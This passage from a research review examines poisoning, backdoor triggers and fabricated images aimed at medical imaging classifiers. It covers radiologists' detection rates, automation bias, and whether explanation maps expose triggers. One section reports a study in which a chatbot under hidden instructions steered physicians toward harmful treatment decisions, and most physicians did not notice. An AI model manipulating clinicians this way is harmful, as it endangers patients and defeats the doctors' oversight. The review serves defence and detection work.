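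Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from diseased ones. They tested the altered images on a classifier with an AUROC of 0.82. Of the 363 mammograms it had originally classified correctly, the alterations changed the classification of 251 (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them worked in 209 of 319.

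This was an evasion attack, not poisoning. It is also debatable whether the classifier was "fooled" in the usual sense. If the software erased every visible sign of cancer, the classifier was right that the image showed none, even though the patient had cancer.

### What training did for five readers

Zhou and colleagues also asked five breast-imaging specialists to judge 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. The specialists identified 29% to 71% of the fakes. They then studied 100 examples, each showing the original, the altered copy and the difference between them, with no further explanation, before judging 440 new images, half of them altered.

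| Reader | Years in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before → after training | Real images identified, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Overall accuracy stayed at about 64% after the training. The share of fakes identified rose from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images identified fell from 83% to 78%. These averages give little support to Zhou and colleagues' view that the training is promising. Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 mostly became more suspicious, catching more fakes but rejecting even more real images. After the training, Reader 5 called real mammograms fake more often than she caught actual fakes. The training was brief and unguided, so a longer, guided course might work better.

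An earlier part of the experiment shows that suspicion alone can lead readers to reject real images. The readers judged 100 real mammograms without knowing whether the set contained fakes. Three of the five readers accepted only 53% to 60% of them as real, even though they had just looked at 100 others they knew were real. The researchers had shrunk all the images, which may have made the real ones look odd. Reader 4 accepted 60% of real mammograms in this test but 94% in the next one, which contained fakes. She may have needed to see some fakes before she could judge what was normal.

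### X-rays of patients who never existed

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, a study by Tordjman and colleagues (2026) published in *Radiology* and reported by The Straits Times, 17 radiologists judged two sets of radiographs. The first had 77 genuine images of various parts of the body and 77 made with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT. The second had 55 genuine chest X-rays and 55 made with RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator from Stanford.

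At first, the radiologists thought they were assessing image quality and making diagnoses. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed AI-generated images in the first set, but some accounts present the percentage as a share of the images. MedBound Times's *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, for example, reports that radiologists correctly identified fake images only 41% of the time. The study's actual result is in one way more worrying, because the other ten radiologists looked through 77 fakes without realising that there were any.

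Even the seven radiologists who noticed had some help. The researchers had asked the radiologists whether they noticed anything unusual, according to RSNA's press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Someone sorting training images may never be asked that. Many of the radiologists also had no reason to suspect fabricated images, since 76% hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, according to *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026).

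After the warning, the radiologists averaged 75% accuracy on the GPT-4o set (95% confidence interval 68–81%) and 70% on the RoentGen set (62–78%). Individual accuracy on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%, so detection depends heavily on the reviewer. Hall's *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. If that applies to the GPT-4o set, the radiologists must also have judged about 30% of its genuine images to be fake to average 75%.

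Tordjman said the fakes often looked "too perfect". RSNA lists overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, very symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures that often broke only one side of the bone. Hall reports that the most common clues were smooth bones with an outer layer of even thickness (47% of cases), uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). A reviewer could learn to look for these clues, but they are faults of particular software. Tordjman and colleagues ran the study between April and August 2025, and acknowledge that later versions of the software may not leave the same traces.

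AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a survey by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, published in *Clinical Radiology* in July 2026. They showed 182 radiologists 20 synthetic images and 10 real ones. The radiologists correctly classified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

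The radiologists correctly classified 70% of CT images and 77% of MRI images, compared with 88% of ultrasound images and 91% of X-rays. AuntMinnie reports that these differences were not statistically significant. The survey had only 30 images, so each percentage is based on very few. The three most convincing fakes were all head CT scans, and only 24% of the radiologists recognised the hardest one as synthetic. The radiologists were about as confident about synthetic images as about real ones, so a reviewer's confidence is little help in telling whether an image is real.

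EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* adds that Cronshaw and Williams made the fakes by adapting Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general-purpose image generator, with only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan. Nearly all the reference images showed normal anatomy, so the survey provides little evidence about fabricated disease. The generator dates from 2022, and newer ones may well produce better fakes.

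### Newer generators and edited films

How often experts recognise synthetic images depends heavily on the type of generator. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the polyp images made with a GAN. But when the images came from diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, they mistook more than three-quarters for real images or altered copies of real ones. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists declined to say which X-ray was synthetic about 42% of the time, and when they did choose, they were right only 50.4% of the time.

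Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested images from two newer systems, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, each meant to show one of four diseases. They correctly identified 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and 92.4% of the real ones. Readers in Tordjman's study and the Edinburgh survey caught a much larger share of the fakes, but the images and procedures differed too much for a direct comparison.

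The hardest fakes to recognise started as real films. When the software worked from a text description alone, the radiologists caught 56.1% of the results. When it also received a normal X-ray to work from, they caught only 34.0%. The software could then keep much of a real patient's anatomy and the grain of a real film, and had to invent only the disease. A hospital that contributes training data has plenty of normal films, so this result may be the most relevant one to poisoning. (The technique also has legitimate uses: the researchers behind *RoentMod* (2026) add disease to normal chest X-rays to find out where classifiers rely on shortcuts.)

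Having a real film for comparison helped radiologists considerably. Wang and colleagues took the edited films that each radiologist had missed and showed them again, each beside a real film of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 82% of pairs, or about 63% after correcting for guessing. A curator could keep trusted films open for comparison, but would still have to decide whether the film under review was fake at all, which is harder than picking the fake from a pair.

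### Does experience help?

Experience seems to matter little. Tordjman's readers had between 0 and 40 years of experience, which did not correlate with their accuracy. The Edinburgh survey found no effect of experience or of familiarity with AI. *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021) also found no significant difference in accuracy between groups of readers with different levels of experience. Its ten readers were right 59.4% of the time overall, but did no better than guessing on the synthetic scans.

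Wang and colleagues' side-by-side test is a possible exception. The two radiologists with the most experience (20 and 16 years) identified more than 90% of the fakes they had previously missed, while the other two identified 61% to 79%. Four radiologists are too few to establish a link between experience and detection, and each saw a different set of missed images.

Specialist knowledge of the body part shown seems to help radiologists recognise fabricated images. In Tordjman and colleagues' study, musculoskeletal radiologists were significantly more accurate than other specialists, perhaps because many of the clues were in the bones. In the Edinburgh survey, radiologists with a relevant specialist interest classified 80.7% of images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the others. The difference is only about one extra correct answer in 26 images, but it is still a reason to give chest films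 to chest radiologists.

### When only one image in a hundred is fake

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 100 fakes, and a radiologist checks them all with the accuracy found in the Edinburgh survey. The radiologist flags 75 of the fakes. But 16.6% of the 9,900 real images also look suspicious, which adds about 1,643 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is:

75 / (75 + 1,643) ≈ 4%

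Someone would have to check about 23 flagged images to find each fake. Wang and colleagues' radiologists were less suspicious. They would have flagged only about 750 real images but also just 45 of the fakes, so about 6% of their flags would be correct. A reader with a higher false-alarm rate would do worse. In a test of synthetic dental X-rays reported in *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), six readers mistook 38.9% of the real images for synthetic ones.

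A second reader could help, depending on how the hospital combines the two readers' answers. The table assumes the readers make mistakes independently. It also includes an automatic filter that Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) tested in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*. On chest X-rays, the filter caught 93.5% of fakes from a generator it hadn't been trained on, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of real films.

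| Check | Fakes flagged, of 100 | Real images flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 75 | 1,643 | 4% |
| Two readers, both must flag the image | 56 | 273 | 17% |
| Two readers, either may flag the image | 94 | 3,014 | 3% |
| Filter alone | 94 | 474 | 16% |
| Filter, then one reader checks what it flagged | 70 | 79 | 47% |

Requiring both readers to agree removes most false alarms but loses about 19 more fakes. The loss could be far greater with the hardest images. Wang and colleagues' radiologists agreed only slightly better than chance on which of the edited films were fake (a kappa of 0.13). At that level of agreement, two readers who each caught 34% of those films would both flag only about 14% of them, and at least one reader would flag about 54%.

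Using the filter first and then a reader looks best, and the reader has to check only 568 images instead of 10,000. But the filter's false alarms may also look odd to the reader, for the same reasons, which would lower the 47%. The filter can also produce many more false alarms on films from a different source. Shahriyar and colleagues used 3,000 genuine films from the NIH collection to set a threshold that would flag about 5% of similar genuine films. The same threshold flagged 59.4% of 957 genuine films from Indiana University. At that rate, the filter would flag about 5,900 of the 9,900 genuine images.

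Moderate JPEG compression caused a similar problem, with the filter flagging 82% of genuine NIH films as fake. Resetting the threshold on compressed films reduced false alarms to 6.5%, but the filter then caught only 48.6% of the fakes. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate such a filter on trusted films from the same source, processed in the same way. The result also applies only to fully synthetic images. Shahriyar and colleagues tried another detector, built to find local tampering such as an added lesion, but it labelled 59.3% of genuine NIH films as fake.

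They argue that no inspection of the pixels can establish that a patient was ever examined, so a repository also needs records of where each image came from. (Digital signatures attached when the scanner takes the image are one way to supply them.)

Unreliable readers could be more useful if the share of images they flag were compared across contributors, as with false labels. Suppose all 100 fakes came from one contributor, who also supplied 900 genuine images. A reader with the accuracy found in the Edinburgh survey would flag about 224 of that contributor's 1,000 images, compared with about 166 of 1,000 from an honest contributor. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, but unusual equipment or image processing could, so the next step would be to examine the contributor's original scanner files.

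## What clinicians notice when a poisoned classifier is in use

Clinicians who use a classifier see one patient at a time and usually learn the true diagnosis late or never, so a miss that an attacker planned looks to them like any other miss.

### One extra miss per 1,000 patients

Take 1,000 patients who have chest X-rays, 10% of them with pneumonia. An attacker has used false labels to make the classifier miss pneumonia in one group, which makes up 5% of the patients. Sensitivity in that group has dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, and it is still 0.90 for everyone else. The number of extra missed cases is:

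1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 1

The table scales this up to a radiologist who reads 2,000 films a year and a department of ten such radiologists.

| | 1,000 patients | One radiologist's year | The department's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients with pneumonia | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Missed by a clean classifier | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Missed by the poisoned classifier | 11 | 22 | 220 |
| Patients with pneumonia in the targeted group | 5 | 10 | 100 |
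| Missed by a clean classifier | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Missed by the poisoned classifier | 1.5 | 3 | 30 |

The radiologist has no realistic chance of noticing two extra misses in a year, because the total for a clean classifier would typically vary by about four through luck. Three misses in the targeted group, where one is normal, would also be weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean classifier would miss at least three of ten pneumonias about 7% of the time. If the radiologist sorted all the patients into 20 groups of this size, at least one group would reach three misses in about three years out of four, even with a clean classifier. To make these comparisons at all, the radiologist would have to know every patient's true diagnosis and count the misses by group.

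The department as a whole is better placed to detect the fault. A clean classifier would almost never miss 30 of the group's 100 pneumonias, so anyone who pooled the cases and looked at the right group would see it.

Other attacks cause fewer extra misses. A backdoor causes none while its trigger is absent, and a clean-label attack on one patient's film causes only one, which would not stand out however many results were pooled.

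### Why the true diagnosis rarely comes back

A diagnostic error may never be discovered, and the physician who made it often never learns the outcome because patients see many physicians, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*. Radiologists have particular trouble learning outcomes because other physicians usually treat the patient, according to *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval*. One clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said that they often got no feedback unless the treatment failed and the patient came back.

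Clinicians get more feedback when they suspect disease than when they rule it out. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* describes how radiologists who send a woman for a biopsy can compare their opinion with the pathologist's. A woman they clear has no biopsy, so there is nothing to compare. A classifier poisoned to report disease as healthy therefore errs in the cases that doctors are least likely to hear about again.

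Even prompt feedback may not be enough for clinicians to notice that an AI system's output is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians in all. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI system had supposedly sorted by how well they would respond to a drug, but the sorting was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of the patients in each group recovered if given the drug and 20% if not, and the physicians saw the outcome straight after each decision. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 in the supposedly responsive patients and 51 in the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

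The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the AI's label against, and trusting it may have been reasonable at first. But they probably made the mistake partly because the label shaped the evidence they collected. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients it labeled responsive and only 56% of the others. The same problem applies to X-rays, because a radiologist who accepts "no pneumonia" and orders no further test gets no evidence that could contradict it.

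### How a wrong answer changes the reading

The poisoned classifier misses one extra case of pneumonia in every 1,000 patients. This harms the patient only if the clinician, who can also look at the film, misses the pneumonia too. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have differed, makes the clinician more likely to miss it.

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in Rhode Island measured this effect with a fake AI program. Six radiologists, with 1 to 14 years of experience, read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a result for each X-ray that they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had made up the results, and 12 of the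 90 were wrong, with four cancer patients marked normal and eight healthy patients marked abnormal. One radiologist doubted the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five.

On their own, the radiologists missed the four cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the program called the same films normal, they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the result. The rate of unnecessary follow-up scans on the eight healthy films rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The figures for missed cancers are rough because they come from only 20 readings per session (the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%). The researchers had picked films that readers were likely to get right alone, so a wrong "normal" can lead radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found easily, though they still caught the cancers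 in at least two-thirds of readings.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial program and its real errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the program's prompts. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had flagged, many more errors than a clinic would normally see. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47).

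The readers handled false alarms much better. Their specificity on the 14 wrongly flagged cases rose from 21% to 39% with the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the program, although it had placed three prompts on the images. The prompts gave suspicion scores of only 10% or 35%, so the readers may have found them reassuring. False alarms misled the radiologists in Rhode Island, so the two experiments had different results for that kind of error. In both, however, readers were misled when the program missed disease, which is the error an attacker who wants to hide disease would choose.

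The mammography experiment was a pilot with one company's software, and Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI. But they were experienced screeners, and they missed most of the cancers that the program missed.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a clinician might catch the poisoned classifier's extra pneumonia diagnoses between 39% and 79% of the time. This range is rough because neither experiment involved pneumonia.

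Subgroup poisoning causes errors on a particular type of patient, and errors of this kind can mislead clinicians too. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports an experiment in which about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time alone and 61.7% with a deliberately biased model. One such model tended to report heart failure in overweight patients. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions another that relied on low bone density in patients over 80. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to work out the pattern.

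### Who resists, and what helps

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build the readers' trust. Clinicians come to trust a poisoned classifier in the same way, because it is right about nearly every patient.

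In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms swayed inexperienced readers of brain scans but had no effect on very experienced ones. However, the study had only nine readers, so there were few at each level of experience.

The Rhode Island researchers tried two changes. In one session they told the radiologists that the hospital would not keep the AI result in the patient's file. The rates of unnecessary follow-up scans (80.5% compared with 86.0%) and missed cancers (26.7% compared with 33.0%) were both lower than when the result stayed on file, though the difference in missed cancers could be chance. In another session the program drew a box around any area it flagged as suspicious, and the rate of missed cancers fell to 20.7%. The missed cancers had no box, since the program had classified them as normal. The researchers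 suggest that boxes on other films left the radiologists with more attention for the rest. But this session always came last, after the radiologists had read the films three times, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

According to RSNA, Dratsch has proposed showing readers the probability behind each AI output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities may do little against a backdoor, which can make the classifier assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Accountability could also backfire if doctors worry most about being on record as having overruled the AI, as the Rhode Island result suggests they might.

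Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer is the most promising safeguard, although its measured benefit is small. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings on 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight entered their own answers before seeing the results and could then revise them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often (89% of findings compared with 91%), whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was wrong on the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's results from the start. With so few readers, that difference could be due to chance.

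The radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's took no longer, and they later revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. On findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because both groups were already looking carefully.

One drawback was that radiologists who had committed to an answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A radiologist who overrules a poisoned classifier without telling anyone protects that patient, but nobody else learns of the error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal that would help, in which readers would write down their impression before seeing the AI's and departments would use the disagreements for teaching.

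### Physicians misled by a chatbot

None of these experiments involved an AI system that someone had sabotaged. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint from October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation using a conversational model instead of an image classifier. They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make diagnostic and treatment decisions on neurocritical care cases that were within their expertise. Each physician consulted the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones.

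The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% of the time with the misleading one. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

The 49% figure doesn't apply to image classifiers. A chatbot can argue, answer objections and tailor its wording to the doctor, while a classifier usually gives only a score or a label. The researchers also got the harmful advice by instructing the model, without changing its training data. And the chatbot gave physicians misleading advice on one decision after another, whereas a poisoned classifier might err on one extra patient in 1,000.

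Clinicians who notice something odd about a poisoned classifier will probably not suspect sabotage. If physicians rarely suspected manipulation after being steered repeatedly, a radiologist is unlikely to suspect it after one missed pneumonia.

### Noticing the fault without finding the cause

A clinician can help expose poisoning without suspecting it. A radiologist who sees an obvious miss can report that the program failed. Several such reports about the same scanner or the same kind of patient are enough for a department to investigate.

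However, some of the misses that radiologists report will be their own mistakes. In the department example, the targeted group has 1,000 patients a year, 100 with pneumonia and 900 without. Assume that radiologists catch and log two-thirds of the classifier's misses, about the worst rate in the Rhode Island experiment. The group's log would then contain 20 real misses with the poisoned classifier, compared with about seven with a clean one. If radiologists also wrongly overrule the classifier on 5% of the 810 healthy films that it correctly clears, they add about 40 false reports whether or not it is poisoned. Poisoning therefore raises the total from about 47 to 60, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up scan or a senior reader has to settle the disagreements before the rise from seven to 20 real misses becomes visible.

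Departments may also fail to connect the reports they already have. An interviewee in *Understanding the roles of three academic communities* recalled research showing that patient safety reports often record harm from a wrong diagnosis without identifying the diagnosis as the cause. Clinicians seem willing to look at pooled figures, since those in the emergency department study liked seeing their own diagnostic performance beside their colleagues'. A doctor who ignores the classifier altogether avoids its errors but has no reason to report them.

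A department that confirms a fault still has to consider many causes other than poisoning. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that a program may make more errors on a new population, and that technical updates can change the AI's output by altering images in ways people don't notice. In an editorial on the mammography pilot, quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook changes in performance after an update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI systems on a separate set of local cases.

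Even before it knows the cause, the hospital can protect patients by switching the classifier off or no longer relying on it for the affected group. But a lasting repair depends on the cause. If the developer blames a scanner update and retrains the classifier on the same poisoned labels, the new version will probably learn the same error.

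## Whether explanation maps reveal poisoning to a clinician

Some systems show an explanation map next to the diagnosis, which the clinician can check when the diagnosis looks wrong. If the diagnosis depends on a small patch in the corner of a film, the map should highlight that corner. In several experiments, the maps did highlight a planted trigger. But most of those maps came from images that contained the trigger, and the researchers who examined them had planted it themselves.

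### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, starts from the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the film. For a film of 224 × 224 pixels, DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 grids of 7 × 7 cells at this layer.

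The software runs the film through the network and picks the score it will explain, such as the score for pneumonia. It then works backward to find the gradient for every cell, meaning how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient over a grid becomes that grid's weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value in row i and column j of grid k, and Z is the number of cells, in this case 49. The heat in each cell is the weighted sum of all the grids, with negative totals set to zero:

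H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The software stretches this 7 × 7 result over the film and colours it, usually red for high values and blue for low ones. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a 3 × 3 trigger fills less than 1% of it. A clinician would see a warm-coloured area around the trigger but would still have to search for the trigger inside it.

Removing the negative values from a map can hide a trigger. The film in the earlier example scored +3 for pneumonia until someone added a white square worth −8 in the corner. In a network like DenseNet-121, the map's cells add up to the score, apart from a constant, before the software removes the negative ones. If the software maps the pneumonia score, the lung cells total +3 and the corner −8, so the corner is set to zero and the lungs stay highlighted. The clinician sees a sensible map beside the answer "no pneumonia" and will probably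 take the result for an ordinary missed case. If the software maps the "no pneumonia" score instead, the signs swap and the corner is highlighted. A system that draws maps only for diseases could therefore fail to show the triggers that hide disease.

### Small triggers in a known place

Nwadike and colleagues used a trigger that made the model report a disease, so this problem did not arise. They published Grad-CAM maps for one example film, with and without the black square, at three points in training. The maps highlighted the centre of the lungs on the clean film and an area nearer the breastbone, where the square was, on the triggered film. Maps from a middle layer located the square more precisely, but they also highlighted some stray areas on the clean film.

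However, the researchers knew where the square was and could compare the map with the clean film's. A radiologist would have only one map, and a highlighted area near the breastbone isn't obviously wrong on a chest film. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test triggers placed where a clinician would expect to find disease.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, used planted triggers to score explanation methods. Normally nobody can check an explanation map, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. With a planted trigger, the researchers know which pixels the map should highlight. They poisoned 10% of the training images from a collection of 21,165 chest X-rays labelled as normal, COVID-19, lung opacity or viral pneumonia. The poisoned models averaged 93.4% accuracy on clean X-rays, compared with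 94.0% before poisoning, and every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Sun and colleagues measured how closely the region each method highlighted matched the trigger. They divided the area the two share by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows four of their seven methods. Guided backpropagation traces positive gradients back to individual pixels, occlusion covers one region at a time and records the change in the prediction, and LIME switches groups of neighbouring pixels on and off.

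| Method | 20-pixel square, corner | 60-pixel square, corner | 20-pixel square, centre | 20-pixel circle, random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Even with a score of 0.05, a Grad-CAM map could help a radiologist notice the square. A region that covered the whole 20 × 20 square and scored 0.05 would take up about 9% of the film, and a highlighted patch of that size in a corner could catch the eye. But Sun and colleagues also replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the original film to see whether this restored the classifier's original answer. With Grad-CAM, it did so 56% of the time for the smallest corner square and 13% for the largest, so the map often failed to cover the pixels that had changed the answer.

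Guided backpropagation might not be a reliable replacement. Sun and colleagues note that gradient maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. A hard-edged square might therefore stand out whether or not the model relies on it. The best method also changed with the trigger, and a clinician who suspects poisoning doesn't know what the trigger looks like. No clinicians took part in the study.

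### Triggers without a clear location

*Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) compares three triggers that differ in how much of the image they occupy. The "binary" trigger raises the black background of a brain MRI by a single grey level, which nobody would see. The Perlin noise trigger shifts pixels according to a smooth random pattern, so the whole scan looks slightly distorted. The physical mark is a pen mark that doctors had made on the skin in some photographs from a public collection of skin lesion images.

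They used a poisoning rate of 10%, taken from earlier studies. For the pen marks, this is 10% of the malignant class, or 335 of its 3,350 photographs. All 335 were labelled malignant, but 294 of them showed benign lesions. Across both classes, the rate is about 5%. The binary trigger succeeded every time, and the other two triggers succeeded 96% of the time.

The explanation maps worked best on the pen marks. Every method tried highlighted the ink and not the lesion, which a dermatologist would surely find odd.

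On a triggered brain scan with no tumour, Guided Grad-CAM (a sharper variant of Grad-CAM) and Input×Gradient both failed to highlight the altered background. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which probably explains its failure, since the background is almost black. A plain saliency map, which shows only the gradients, did highlight the background, even on a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpreted this as the model checking for the trigger. If they are right, a map could sometimes expose a backdoor before anyone uses it. However, the map would need to be compared with one from a clean model on the same scan, because gradient maps are often speckled.

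Nikulins and colleagues also tested the maps with deletion and insertion curves, using 25 images per trigger. For a deletion curve, software removes the pixels that the map ranks as most important, 250 at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. For an insertion curve, it starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. If the map is good, confidence drops early during deletion and rises early during insertion.

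For the binary trigger, the saliency map's deletion curve fell late and its insertion curve rose gradually. That fits a trigger spread over the whole background, which still works after part of it is deleted. For the Perlin noise trigger, the curves were erratic. This trigger distorts the same tissue that the model uses to diagnose unpoisoned images, so a clinician who saw the brain highlighted would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

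The deletion curves for the pen marks changed abruptly, and Nikulins and colleagues conclude that all three methods found the ink. But their software replaced deleted pixels with white, and the model classified an entirely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, so the maps are better evidence here than the curves.

### Wrong labels can leave the map on the lungs

An explanation map may look normal even when the model was trained on poisoned labels. A model that has learned to label women with pneumonia as healthy still has to use the lungs, and it can infer the patient's sex from features spread over much of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites a similar case, in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it.

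Software may still find traces of poisoning in a model's explanations. In a master's thesis at United Arab Emirates University, *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Asgar (2025) extracted numerical features from the explanations of chest X-ray models, some trained on flipped labels. A second classifier used these features to separate the clean models from the poisoned ones with an AUROC of 0.86. It classifies whole models and can't identify a poisoned X-ray or a wrong diagnosis. It was also trained on examples of both clean and poisoned models, while a radiologist usually has one model and no clean version to compare it with.

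*Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* also uses an algorithm to compare Grad-CAM patterns between the participants in federated training and find those whose labels are flipped.

### What clinicians do with the maps

The closest test on clinicians used biased models, not poisoned ones. It was part of the 2022–2023 experiment on acute respiratory failure, in which biased predictions made doctors, nurses and physician assistants less accurate. The University of Michigan published one of the maps. The researchers had trained the model to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so the map highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, outside the lungs. That is about as clear a warning as such a map can give. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. According to Healthcare Dive, showing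 clinicians the maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy they lost to the biased models, and the gain was not statistically significant.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed Grad-CAM maps and AI diagnoses to 94 radiographers and students. The model was correct on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands. Its feedback generally helped participants, but not when the AI was wrong. The participants answered in 2021, and people who read medical images may have become warier of AI since.

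Maps help clinicians more when the model is right. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of that gain may come from seeing the images twice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test that separates the effect of the map from that of the AI's answer. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the answer alone and to 88.5% with a map as well. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

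Clinicians can also reject explanation maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained that the highlights were broad and generic and often missed the target. Five distrusted the model completely, and the other two leaned towards distrust. That scepticism protects patients from a bad model, but a radiologist who expects maps to be inaccurate won't read a stray hot spot as a sign of poisoning.

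### Odd maps from clean models

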